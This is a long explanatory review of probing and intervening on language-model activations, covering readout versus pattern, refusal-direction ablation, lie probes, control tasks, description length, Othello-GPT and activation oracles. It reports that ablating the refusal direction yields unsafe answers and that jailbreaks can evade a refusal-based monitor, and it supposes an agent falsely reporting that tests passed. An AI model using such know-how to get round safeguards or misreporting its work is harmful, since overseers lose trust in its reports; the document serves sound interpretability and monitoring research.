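Comparing decoding with behaviour gives some evidence of whether the brain uses the decoded information. In one experiment, classifiers could decode an object's shape from the lateral occipital cortex only on trials where the person had judged the shape correctly, whereas decoding from earlier visual areas worked equally well on correct and incorrect trials. This suggests that people rely on the lateral occipital cortex for the judgement. Ritchie and colleagues still consider such evidence insufficient, because an area may carry information that only correlates with the information the brain uses.

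Researchers who study language models have an advantage over neuroscientists because they can read every entry of an activation exactly and change the activation in the middle of a computation. But a probe is as likely as a brain decoder to pick up information that the system it reads doesn't use, since it has thousands of entries to combine.

### The direction that reads and the direction that writes

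Even if a model uses a concept, the probe's weights may point in a different direction from the one in which the concept changes the activation. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, show this with an example that has two entries:

*x*₁ = *T* + *D*

*x*₂ = *D*

Here *T* is the target and *D* is a distractor, such as a heartbeat in a brain recording or the length of a text in a language model. A probe with weights (1, −1) recovers the target exactly, because *x*₁ − *x*₂ = *T*. But when *T* rises by 1 and *D* stays the same, the activation moves by (1, 0), which is 45 degrees away from the probe's direction. The second entry doesn't depend on the target, but the probe gives it a weight equal in size to the first entry's to cancel the distractor.

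The weights (1, −1) are the readout, and (1, 0) is the pattern. Haufe and colleagues prove that one can recover the pattern from the readout with the formula

*A* = Σ*ₓ* *W* Σ*ₛ*⁻¹

where *A* is the pattern and *W* the readout. Σ*ₓ* is the covariance matrix of the activation's entries, which records how much each entry varies and how each pair varies together. Σ*ₛ* is the covariance matrix of the scores, which for a single probe is just the variance of its score.

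Suppose that *T* and *D* are unrelated and have variances of 1 and 4. Then *x*₁ has a variance of 5, *x*₂ has a variance of 4, and their covariance is 4. Multiplying Σ*ₓ* by the readout gives

- first entry: 5 × 1 + 4 × (−1) = 1
- second entry: 4 × 1 + 4 × (−1) = 0

The score equals *T*, so its variance is 1, and dividing by 1 leaves (1, 0), the correct pattern. For a single probe, the formula gives how much each entry tends to change when the score rises by one unit.

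A classifier's weights can differ greatly from the pattern in the data. Haufe and colleagues simulated 64-channel recordings containing a known pattern and fitted classifiers to them. The classifiers' weights correlated with the true pattern at between 0.44 and 0.76, depending on how the fitting penalised large weights. The patterns they recovered from the same classifiers correlated with it at 0.96 or more.

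The formula does not separate attributes that occur together. If *T* and *D* have a covariance of 0.5, it gives (1.5, 0.5), which mixes some of the distractor into the pattern. Kia, Vega Pons and colleagues (2017) add in *Interpretability of Multivariate Brain Maps in Linear Brain Decoding* that the covariance matrix is hard to estimate from a small sample. That problem is milder for a single probe, which needs only the covariance of each entry with the score, not of every pair of entries.

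A difference-of-means probe estimates the pattern. If the distractor is equally common in both classes, it cancels out when one class average is subtracted from the other, leaving (1, 0). Logistic regression estimates the readout instead. The difference matters when someone adds a direction to an activation to change the model's behaviour. If the activation starts at (0, 0), where *T* and *D* are both 0, adding the pattern gives (1, 0), which means *T* = 1 and *D* = 0, as intended. Adding the readout gives (1, −1), which means *T* = 2 and *D* = −1, so the target changes by twice the intended amount and the distractor changes too.

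Knowing the pattern still does not settle the use claim, because the later layers might ignore both entries.

### Removing, adding and swapping

Researchers usually intervene on a direction by removing it or adding to it. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) gives the standard formulas. If *r̂* is the direction scaled to a length of 1, then

removing: *h̃* = *h* − (*r̂*·*h*) *r̂*

adding: *h̃* = *h* + *α* *r̂*

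where *h* is the original activation, *h̃* the altered one, and *α* sets the strength. With *h* = (3, 1) and *r̂* = (1, 0), removal gives (0, 1), and adding with a strength of 2 gives (5, 1). The model then carries on from the altered activation.

If a behaviour stops when researchers remove a direction, the direction was necessary for it under the conditions they tested. If adding the direction produces the behaviour in texts where it would not otherwise occur, the direction was sufficient. A third intervention, swapping, replaces an activation with one the model computed for a different input or at a different point in the text.

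Any large change to an activation might alter what the model does, so these experiments need controls. One is to make an equally large change in a random direction. Another is to measure behaviour that should not change, such as whether the model still writes coherent text.

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, ran an activation swap with unusually thorough controls. They had Qwen3.5-4B reason in writing about puzzles with several candidate answers. Just before the model named one candidate, B, they replaced its layer-20 activation with the one from just before it named another, C.

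| Source of the replacement | Next candidate named was C |
|---|---|
| Just before a mention of C | 70.0% |
| A random point in the same text | 8.6% |
| Just before another mention of B | 0.6% |
| Random noise of matching size | 0.3% |

The controls show that the effect came from C's identity, not the disturbance. But Han and colleagues point out that the whole activation just before a name has to carry whatever the model needs to write that name, so the result is mostly expected. The result also isn't evidence about any particular probe, because they swapped every entry, not only the component that a probe reads.

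Removal poses a different difficulty, because it can leave part of the target in place or remove other information too. If researchers remove the readout (1, −1) from the activation (*T* + *D*, *D*), both entries become *D* + *T*/2, and a probe along that direction scores every text 0. But if the model's later layers read the first entry, half of the target's effect remains. Removing the pattern (1, 0) instead leaves (0, *D*), which eliminates the target but also removes the distractor from the first entry, where the model might have needed it.

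A good removal would therefore be complete, erasing all of the target, and selective, without changing anything else. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) attributes these two requirements to Marc Canby and colleagues. It also describes an early use of the method, which Yanai Elazar and colleagues called amnesic probing. In 2021 they removed the information that a probe had identified, then measured how much the model's performance fell. They found that a probe's accuracy in decoding a property was a poor guide to how much the model depended on that property.

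### The refusal direction

The best-known positive result is about how chat models refuse harmful requests. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues (2024) computed a difference-of-means direction for each of several models and tested whether it was necessary and sufficient for refusal. To test necessity, they used 100 harmful instructions, nearly all of which the models refused without intervention. Removing the direction at every layer and token made the models refuse far fewer and often give unsafe answers. To test sufficiency, the researchers added the direction while the models answered harmless instructions, and the models began to refuse those.

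This is much stronger evidence than any AUROC that the model uses the direction, because intervening on it both increased and decreased the same behaviour. Removing the direction at every layer also made it harder for later layers to restore what had been removed earlier.

Later work casts doubt on the claim that a single direction controls refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises two follow-ups from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness, which they read at the user's instruction, from a direction for refusal, which they read just after it. Some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) suppress refusal while the activation still marks the request as harmful. A monitor that read the refusal direction could miss those requests,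 even though the model uses that direction.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 categories of refusal, including refusals made on safety grounds, because the model lacks an ability, or because the request is too vague. Each category has its own direction, and the safety-related directions resemble one another more than the rest. Steering along any of them produces much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, but removing a direction leaves other components of refusal in place. The finding of Arditi and colleagues therefore still holds as a claim about what happens when someone changes the direction they found, but it does not show that models have only one way to refuse.

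### Taking a truth probe apart

A direction can affect a model's behaviour even if much of what a probe reads along that direction does not. Tiwari and colleagues tested whether this happens with a probe that separates true statements from false ones. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively, gave it factual statements on topics such as cities and inventors, and had it reply "True" or "False". The probe, which reads layer 20, had an AUROC of 0.98.

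In the first test, removing the probe's whole direction at that layer changed 18.1% of the answers. The direction therefore affects what the model says, though most answers stayed the same.

To see which parts of the direction were responsible, they used a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that approximates each activation as a sum of a few "features" chosen from 16,384, each with its own direction. They ranked the features by how closely their directions align with the probe's weights, and again by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" is to small changes in them. The top 100 on the two lists had only 12 features in common, though chance would give fewer than one.

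Then they removed features in sets of equal size. Removing the features shared by both lists changed between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on the size of the set. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. In a stricter test, they chose the features using half of the statements and measured the effect on the other half. Removing shared features then changed 12.2% of the answers, compared with 8.5% for probe-only features and 1.0% for random ones, so the gap between shared and probe-only features was much narrower.

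The next table compares several ways of choosing 16 features. The last column gives the relative change in the probe's own reading.

| Features removed | Answers changed | Change in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Largest actual contribution to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| Shared by both lists | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Closest to the probe's weights | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Highest sensitivity | 5.4% | 0.055 |
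| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

Removing the 16 features closest to the probe's weights moved the probe's reading over three times as far as removing the shared features did, but changed half as many answers. It also took away more of the activation, so a smaller disturbance does not explain why fewer answers changed.

The first row limits the conclusion, because its features also came from the probe but were selected by how strongly each one is active as well as how well it aligns with the weights. The probe did contain good information about what the model uses, but alignment alone was a poor way to extract it. Haufe and colleagues' formula makes a related correction by multiplying the weights by the covariance of the entries.

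When Tiwari and colleagues removed the shared features on 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way. The share of factually correct answers fell from 40% to 33%. Removing the features pushed the model towards saying "False" and did not make it more honest, so it would be wrong to describe them as the model's mechanism for lying.

They also explain why they did not take apart a logistic regression probe. When they varied the penalty on large weights, its training accuracy stayed at 98% or more, but the features with the largest weights changed almost completely. There may be no single set of features that such a probe relies on, and therefore no single claim to test about whether the model uses them.

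### Whether the best detector steers best

If logistic regression finds readouts and the difference of means finds patterns, logistic regression should be better at detecting a concept and the difference of means better at changing the model's behaviour. Several earlier studies together suggested this. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, tested both methods on deception, high stakes and sycophancy in one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

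They measured detection by AUROC on new kinds of text. For steering, they showed the model a transcript and asked a yes-or-no question about it, such as whether the assistant was being deceptive. They altered the model's activations on a transcript without the behaviour and measured how far its answer moved. On their scale, 0 means no movement, and 1 means the answer moved all the way to its usual value for transcripts with the behaviour.

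The expected split between detection and steering appeared for deception and high stakes. For high stakes, logistic regression detected best, with an AUROC of 0.774 against 0.737 for the difference of means. At the highest steering strength, the difference of means moved the answer by 1.34 and logistic regression moved it by 0.32. On one deception set, adding the logistic regression direction made the model slightly less likely to call the assistant deceptive.

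For sycophancy, the result reversed. A difference-of-means probe on the last token detected best, and a form of logistic regression that learns which tokens to weight steered best. Bajwa and Poesio suspect the reversal came from their data. The sycophantic and candid replies differed mainly in the final word, so averaging over the whole reply diluted the difference-of-means direction they used for steering. They never steered with the last-token direction that had detected best. Using logistic regression to detect and mean differences to steer is a sensible starting point, but whether it works best depends on the concept, the data and how the probe combines tokens.

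For high stakes and sycophancy, detection worked best at layers 20 and 19, while steering worked best at layers 6 to 10. The researchers fitted new directions at those earlier layers, so their steering results do not show that the model uses the directions that detected best. The layer where a probe reads most clearly may come after the model has done most of the relevant computation.

Whether the model appears to use what the probe reads also depends on which behaviour one measures. On real conversations, steering towards high stakes greatly changed the model's yes-or-no judgement but hardly changed the replies it wrote. At one steering strength, the difference-of-means direction for sycophancy made the written replies far more sycophantic but moved the yes-or-no judgement in the opposite direction. The replies also became much less coherent, so their increased sycophancy is hard to interpret.

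### Labels that come from an intervention

Most researchers train a probe first and intervene afterwards. In *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) intervened first and used the result as the probe's training label. They wanted to know whether a model relies on the working it writes out.

In one of their tasks, the model multiplies two-digit numbers. To multiply 47 by 36, for example, it writes the partial products 282 and 1,410, then their sum, 1,692. The researchers change one partial product by up to 9, say from 282 to 285, and let the model continue. If it now writes 1,695, it is adding the written partial products. If it still writes 1,692, it got the answer some other way. They tested each partial product separately and labelled an example as following the working if the sum changed to match in either test. They then trained a probe to predict the label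 from the activation just before the sum. Across their three tasks, the probes were 83% to 91% accurate on new examples.

These labels are better than most because they record what the model did when a step changed. Whether the model relies on its written working is a fact about its computation, but a probe can predict this accurately from a direction that the model does not use. The probe's accuracy is therefore not evidence for a use claim. The meaning of the "not following" label is also uncertain. Hong and colleagues take it to mean that the model recalled the answer directly, but a model that detected and corrected the altered number would get the same label.

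The researchers later trained the models so that the written working agreed better with the probes. To check whether the models had only learned to satisfy the probes, the researchers again altered the partial products in examples where the agreement had improved. This changed the output in 29% of cases before training and 72% afterwards. The trained models therefore relied more on the steps they wrote, which the probe's score alone could not have shown.

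### How an intervention can mislead

An intervention can change behaviour even though the model does not normally use the direction. Suppose the first entry of an activation equals the target *T*, but no later layer reads it. The second entry is always 0 in ordinary use, but later layers would respond if it changed. A probe with weights (1, 1) therefore tracks the target perfectly. Suppose an experiment then replaces the component along (1, 1) of an activation with *T* = 0, which is (0, 0), with that of an activation with *T* = 1, which is (1, 0). The result is (0.5, 0.5). The model behaves differently because the second entry is no longer 0, and later layers respond to a change that never occurs in ordinary use. This could be mistaken for evidence that the model normally uses the probe's direction.

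Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues demonstrated such illusions in 2024, and Lin and Liu (2026) treat their work as the standard warning in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*. The activation (0.5, 0.5) never occurs in ordinary use, and strong steering can also push a model into states that no text would produce. Researchers can reduce the risk by making small changes, checking that the model's other behaviour stays normal, and comparing the altered activations with real ones.

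A null result is even harder to interpret, because the intervention may have failed. Before their swap, Han and colleagues tried to steer the model towards a different candidate along a direction taken from their probe. As a check on the method, they had decided beforehand that steering at the point where the model writes its final answer must change that answer. It changed none of 400 answers, so they called the experiment uninterpretable and drew no causal conclusion. Without that check, a team might have reported that the model does not use what the probe reads.

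A model may also have a backup pathway. If two components carry the same information and either is enough to produce the behaviour, removing one leaves the behaviour unchanged, even though the model uses both. Information at other tokens can also serve as a backup, because later layers can retrieve it.

Effects can also cancel out. As Tiwari and colleagues removed more of the shared features, the proportion of answers that changed rose to 31% at 96 features, then fell to 10% when they removed all 126. Testing only the full set would have shown a fairly weak effect. Counting changed answers can also miss real effects, since a model that strongly prefers "True" may come to prefer it less and still answer "True".

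Good evidence that a model does not use the information a probe reads would therefore have to meet three conditions. The same method has to change behaviour in a case where it should, new probes should be unable to recover the information after it is removed, and the researchers have to decide in advance how small an effect would count as no effect. Han and colleagues' swap changed the final answer in 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without any intervention. They had not decided in advance what would count as no effect, so they decline to conclude that the final answer is insensitive to the swapped activation. Even a study that met all three conditions would cover only the layers, tokens and prompts it tested.

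### Matching causal words to causal evidence

Much of the confusion arises because researchers often move from one of the verbs "encodes", "represents", "uses" and "controls" to the next without new evidence, although the verbs mean different things. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, propose matching the wording of a claim to its place on the "causal ladder" of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The rungs are association (what goes with what), intervention (what happens when someone changes something) and counterfactuals (what would have happened in this particular case). Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher one. They illustrate the ladder with refusal, and the table applies it to a lie probe.

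| Evidence | Wording it supports | Wording that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| The probe predicts lies in new texts | "Lying is decodable at this layer" | "The model represents lying here" |
| Removing the direction changes answers, and random directions do not | "Removing this direction changes answers on prompts like these" | "This is the model's mechanism for lying" |
| The same prompt, rerun with one changed activation, gets a different answer | "This change would have altered this answer" | "The same change would work on other prompts" |

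Joshi and colleagues consider most counterfactual claims about models impossible to verify without carefully controlled data. Anyone can run a language model twice on the same prompt, with and without a change to certain internal numbers, and see what the change does. But to say what the model would have done *if it had not believed the statement*, one also has to show that those numbers are the belief, which rerunning the model can't do.

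Lin and Liu also want researchers to state their assumptions, as economists do when they claim that a policy caused an effect. A paper would say whether its claim is causal, list what must be true for the experiment to support it (for example, that the intervention activated no dormant pathway), test at least one of those assumptions, and explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed. They examined ten papers on the internal workings of models and found that none had a section devoted to such assumptions. They report the same for 30 more, but their coders saw only those papers' titles, abstracts and publication details, which could hardly have revealed such a section.

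By these standards, the truth-probe study supports the claim that when Gemma-2-9B-Instruct is instructed to answer deceptively, removing the probe's direction at layer 20 changes about 18% of its true-or-false answers to simple factual statements. The claim that "the model consults its knowledge of the truth to lie" would need further evidence that the direction encodes what the model takes to be true, and that the model uses the direction to choose the false answer.

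## How a more powerful probe changes what its success shows

A linear probe can only take a weighted sum of the values in an activation. An expressive probe can also compute a third thing from two that the model represents separately, so its success may be due more to the probe than to the model.

Suppose an activation has two entries. The first, *x*₁, is 1 if the model takes a statement to be true and 0 if it takes it to be false. The second, *x*₂, is 1 if the model tells the user that the statement is true and 0 if it says that the statement is false. The model is lying when the two entries differ. A linear probe scores the two kinds of lie, (1, 0) and (0, 1), at *w*₁ + *b* and *w*₂ + *b*. These scores add up to *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b*, and so do the scores of the two kinds of honest answer, (0, 0) and (1, 1). No choice of weights can therefore put both lies above both honest answers. A small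 neural network can do it by computing

max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂) + max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁)

which is 1 for every lie and 0 for every honest answer.

This network would make a perfect monitor. Its score tracks only lying, so it would also pass any test with edited texts. Yet the model in the example never compares the two entries, so it would be wrong to say that the model represents that it is lying. Anyone who draws a conclusion about a model from an expressive probe has to show that the model, not the probe, combined the information.

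### Random labels as a control

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn on its own. They trained probes to recover parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model, choosing among 45 tags for each word. They then trained the same probes on a control task, in which every word in the vocabulary draws a random tag and keeps it wherever it appears. If "cat" draws the tag for adverbs, every "cat" counts as an adverb. Nothing ELMo has learned about grammar helps with such a list, so the probe has to memorise it. The gap between the two results is the probe's selectivity:

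selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network beat the linear probe by 0.1 points on real tags and by 21.6 points on random ones. On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a network was slightly better at the random version (93.0%) than at the real one (92.3%). Low selectivity shows that a probe had the capacity to memorise the real labels, not that it did. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units removed much of that capacity and barely reduced accuracy. Dropout, which switches off random entries during training and is the usual way to restrain a probe, did not reliably help.

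Hewitt and Liang also found what may be a real case of a probe combining separate features. The tags distinguish singular proper nouns from plural ones, and the neural network probe often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as plural. They suspect that the probe separately detected that the word had a plural ending and that it was part of a name, then combined the two. The linear probe made this mistake much less often.

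Selectivity can also change how researchers compare layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). One explanation is that the word is easier to identify from the first layer, and the word alone is often enough to predict the tag.

This explanation also exposes a weakness of control tasks. Activations encode which word is present, so accuracy on random tags depends on the activations as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that uses a language model and a prompt. It scored 74.48% on random tags, which made it look like the least selective probe in the study, although a separate test had suggested otherwise.

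Random tags for words are the right control only if the probe could succeed by memorising words. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning will work when researchers insert it into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well by learning position. One control gives every activation at the same position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among the activations at each position, so a probe trained on them can learn only which positions succeed more often. Against the second control, selectivity measured in AUROC averaged 0.284 on one model and 0.263 on the other, so the real probes also distinguished between activations at the same position. For a lie probe trained on a few hundred prompts, the equivalent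 control would be to give each prompt a random label and test how well the probe learns those labels.

### Why the best probe says least about the model

A year after Hewitt and Liang, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can train. They take the purpose of probing to be estimating how much information the activation *R* carries about the label *T*, which is

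*I*(*T*; *R*) = *H*(*T*) − *H*(*T* | *R*)

*H*(*T*) is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, before anyone sees the activation, and *H*(*T* | *R*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody can compute *H*(*T* | *R*) directly, but it can't be higher than a probe's average penalty, which is −log₂ of the probability the probe gave the right label. Subtracting the penalty from *H*(*T*) therefore gives a minimum for the information the activation carries about the label, and a better probe gives a higher minimum. For English parts of speech, the uncertainty was 3.61 bits, and a probe of the language model BERT reduced it to 0.23, so the activations carry at least 3.38 bits about a word's part of speech.

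A model computes its activations from the text, so they can't carry more information about a sentence's grammar than the sentence does. Different sentences almost certainly produce different activations, so someone could in principle recover the sentence from them, which means they don't carry less information either. A perfect probe would therefore measure how well a sentence determines its grammar, which is a property of English rather than of BERT.

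Pimentel and colleagues also dispute the logic of control tasks. The best possible probe for random tags is a lookup table, so preferring selective probes means preferring probes that are bad at memorising, even though remembering words is a large part of knowing a language. They suggest comparing the activations with a simplified version, such as a fixed list of numbers for each word that ignores context. With the fixed lists, the remaining uncertainty in English was 0.39 bits, and context removed only another 0.16 bits. In six of eleven languages, BERT's activations appeared to carry less information than the fixed lists, which is impossible in theory and happened because the probes had limited training data.

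Pimentel and colleagues' advice to use the best-performing probe is right for a monitor, which should extract as much information as it can. If we used the same standard to decide what a model knows, we would have to conclude that its first layer "knows" nearly everything that its last layer does. Information can be present but hard to extract. For example, the product of two large primes contains all the information about both primes, but finding them can take an enormous amount of work. Pimentel and colleagues accept that models may make information easier to extract, and say that researchers need a rigorous definition of ease.

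### Measuring ease by description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, propose measuring description length. Imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to him in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives the right label a probability of *p*, sending that label takes −log₂ *p* bits. Bob also needs the probe, so the description length is the total number of bits needed to send the labels and convey the probe.

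One method counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights, while another avoids sending them. Alice sends a small first block of labels without a probe. She and the receiver then train the same probe on that block, and she uses it to encode the next block. They retrain on all the labels sent so far and repeat. Suppose there are 1,000 labels with two possible values. Sending them without a probe takes 1,000 bits. If a probe learns from the first 100 to give every later label a probability of 0.9, the total is 100 + 900 × 0.152, or about 237 bits. If a probe guesses until it has seen 500 labels and then predicts equally well, the total is about 576 bits. Both probes end up equally accurate, but the first needed fewer labels to learn the pattern.

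Voita and Titov applied this to Hewitt and Liang's tags, using a network with two hidden layers. Layer 0 in the table is ELMo's representation of each word before any context is added. The lengths come from the method that sends the weights.

| Layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Kilobits, real tags | Kilobits, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 | 267 |
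| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 | 470 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 | 612 |

At layer 0, accuracy alone would suggest that ELMo encodes random tags better than real ones. Description length reverses that order, because the probe needs many more bits to store the random list. Description length also gave more stable results. Across ten versions of the probe, accuracy at layer 0 was higher for random tags in eight, while description length was shorter for real tags in all ten. The method also prunes units that the probe doesn't need. Of the 1,000 units in each hidden layer, probes for real tags kept 33 to 75, and probes for random tags kept 137 to 481.

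Description length helps show whether a probe's accuracy comes from the model's representations or from the probe's own learning, but it doesn't distinguish the intended concept from something correlated with it. If every lie in a training set follows an instruction to deceive, and the model represents that instruction clearly, the labels will have a very short description even if the probe is detecting the instruction rather than the lie. A short description also doesn't show whether later layers use what the probe found.

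### The board inside Othello-GPT

A model trained on the board game Othello shows how easily researchers can mistake a probe's computation for the model's. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board, and a move flips any of the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves. Its training data included no board positions, but after training on 20 million random games, its top choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

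To find out whether a GPT model trained on Othello games keeps track of the board, "Emergent World Representations" trained probes to label each square black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares at every layer, while a small neural network got the error down to 1.7%. The paper concluded that the model represents the board in a nonlinear form.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) then relabelled each disc as "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent.

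| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Small neural network | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

A disc's colour depends on whether it is "mine" and on whose turn it is, just as lying depended on two entries in the earlier example. The model stored whether a disc was "mine" in a form that a weighted sum could extract, and the neural network probe computed the colour by combining this with whose turn it was.

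Li, Hopkins and colleagues included a sensible control. They trained the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of Othello-GPT, which preserves some information about the moves but has learned nothing about the game, and the probe's error never fell below 25%. So most of the computation needed to track the board happened in the trained model rather than in the probe, but the control could not show that the probe performed the last step.

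Intervening on the activations also could not reveal that the model stores squares as "mine" or "yours" rather than black or white. Li and colleagues altered the activations until the probe's output for one square changed colour, and the model's predicted moves changed to suit the new board. This worked because, on any given turn, changing black to white is the same as changing "mine" to "yours" or the reverse. Nanda and colleagues got a similar result by simply adding the "mine" or "yours" direction, with an average of 0.10 errors in the predicted moves, compared with 0.12 for the earlier method and 2.72 with no intervention. An intervention guided by an expressive probe can therefore show that the model uses something the probe reads, even if the probe's label isn't the one that best describes how the model stores it.

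The Othello case is also a reason not to trust a linear probe's failure. With the original labels, the linear probes' results suggested that the model did not clearly represent the board. Nanda and colleagues warn against projecting human preconceptions onto a model, and doubt that there is always one natural description. For example, if a unit in a physics model holds the square of a distance, it encodes distance nonlinearly and squared distance linearly. The finding that a model trained on Othello learns the board has held up. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and concluded that all of them had learned the board's layout.

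### Weighted sums, sparse features and small networks

Even a linear probe can compute a conclusion that the model has not, if the conclusion only requires adding up clues. Anthropic raises this concern about powerful readers of activations, with the example of a model that represents various facts about a user but has not combined them into a prediction that the user is Irish. If the activation separately records that the user mentions Cork, follows hurling and uses Irish slang, a linear probe could weight each clue and reach a high score. To test for this, a researcher can write texts that contain all the clues but make the conclusion plainly false, such as a message from a Polish student who has moved to Cork. If the score stays high, the probe is probably adding up clues.

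A difference-of-means probe can also combine clues, though it is less able than logistic regression to memorise individual examples. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe learned 71.2% of the random tags, so a simple probe is not necessarily selective.

A sparse autoencoder, which Tiwari and colleagues used to take a truth probe apart, computes a weighted sum for each of its thousands of features and sets most of the results to zero. A probe can then add up the features that remain. Like the hidden layer of a small neural network, the autoencoder sets low values to zero, so two suitable features could compute the comparison in the lying example. But the autoencoder learned its features without seeing the probe's labels. If a handful of them predict lying, the distinction was there before anyone looked for lies, although the autoencoder may have done some of the combining. With 16,000 features to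 choose from, a few will fit any small dataset by chance, so researchers should choose features on one part of the data and test them on another.

Sparse features are useful for understanding because people can read the texts that activate each one, which may reveal a nuisance nobody had thought of. Monitors are judged on accuracy, and there the evidence for sparse features is less encouraging. EleutherAI, a research group, notes that in a 2025 comparison by Kantamneni and colleagues, sparse-feature probes outperformed the other methods less often once those methods included attention probes.

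A small neural network may succeed where a linear probe fails for at least two reasons. The model may encode the concept in a form that a weighted sum can't recover, or the small network may have built the concept from simpler parts. To test the second explanation, researchers can train linear probes on likely parts, such as whose turn it is or the model's output, and check whether a simple combination of those probes reproduces the small network's score. They can also try other labels, as Nanda and colleagues did.

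### Attention across tokens and layers

An attention probe can combine information from different places in a text. EleutherAI's version learns two lists of weights, *q* and *v*. For each token's activation *h*, it computes *q*·*h* and adjusts the result for the token's position. It then converts these values into shares that add up to 1. The score is the average of *v*·*h* over all tokens, weighted by those shares. A probe can have several "heads", each with its own *q* and *v*, and add up their scores.

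Suppose a coding agent's log records a failed test, and 2,000 tokens later the agent writes that all tests passed. One of the probe's heads can detect the failure and another can detect the claim, so the probe could flag the false report even if the model never connected the two. The flag would help anyone monitoring the agent, but it would be weak evidence that the model knew its report was false.

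Attention does not always improve a probe's accuracy. On one group of datasets, EleutherAI found that probes with eight heads mostly beat a plain average over tokens, while probes with one head had mixed results. On another group, eight heads were not clearly better than reading only the last token. But the attention weights show which tokens a probe draws on. On biographies labelled by occupation, a one-head probe put its weight on gendered words, the nuisance that Klein had to test for with edited texts.

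### Language models that answer questions about activations

The most expressive probes are language models. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a general-purpose version that answers questions in ordinary language about another model's activations. The oracle's prompt gives the layer number, then one placeholder token for each activation, then a question such as "What is the secret word?". As the oracle processes the prompt, the software adds each activation to the oracle's own activation at the matching placeholder. The oracle usually starts as a copy of the model under study. Researchers train it to answer questions about that model's instructions, classify texts, and predict the words just before or after an activation's position in the text.

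Oracles matched or beat the best earlier method on three of four auditing tasks. One of the four was to find a word that a model hints at but never says. The audited models had gone through extra training that the oracles had no information about.

However, an oracle can give a right answer without learning anything about the model's thinking. It might work out the nearby text from the activations and answer from that, or answer from its own general knowledge. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested both possibilities on two earlier methods of the same kind, using questions such as which currency a country uses. The stronger method, which trains the reader much as an oracle is trained, averaged 64% with Llama 3.1 8B. The same Llama also averaged 64% when given only the text and the question. Ministral 8B did better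 with only the text and the question, averaging 68% compared with 61% for the method.

They then trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from the activations, and gave the reconstruction to an ordinary Llama. On four of six types of question, this did at least as well as reading the activations. The benchmark therefore can't rule out that the reader was reconstructing the text, though the result doesn't prove that it was. In another experiment, the reader had learned facts that the model under study had not, and it tended to make up answers from its own knowledge.

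Released oracles show the same weaknesses. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports three tests in which nearby text can't help, and the oracles were at or near chance on all of them. When asked to predict the answer to a sum before the model had written any of the answer, they produced the same few numbers whatever the sum was. They could not reliably tell whether a model's written reasoning rationalised an answer chosen to please the user. On topics that Chinese models censor, the oracles' answers came mostly from their own knowledge. The oracles did better on tasks close to their training, and could detect a small intervention on the activations before it showed in the text. The paper recommends rerunning every test without the activations.

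An oracle's failure to mention something is also weak evidence that it is absent. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines blind spots for particular concepts in oracles built from specially trained models. It therefore separates whether a concept is decodable from the activations, how likely the oracle is to produce the right word, and what the oracle writes.

An oracle that reconstructs the text and judges it correctly can still be used for monitoring, because it catches the case. But someone could get the same verdict by giving the text to a language model, and as Anthropic points out, answering a single question with an oracle takes more computation than producing the activation did.

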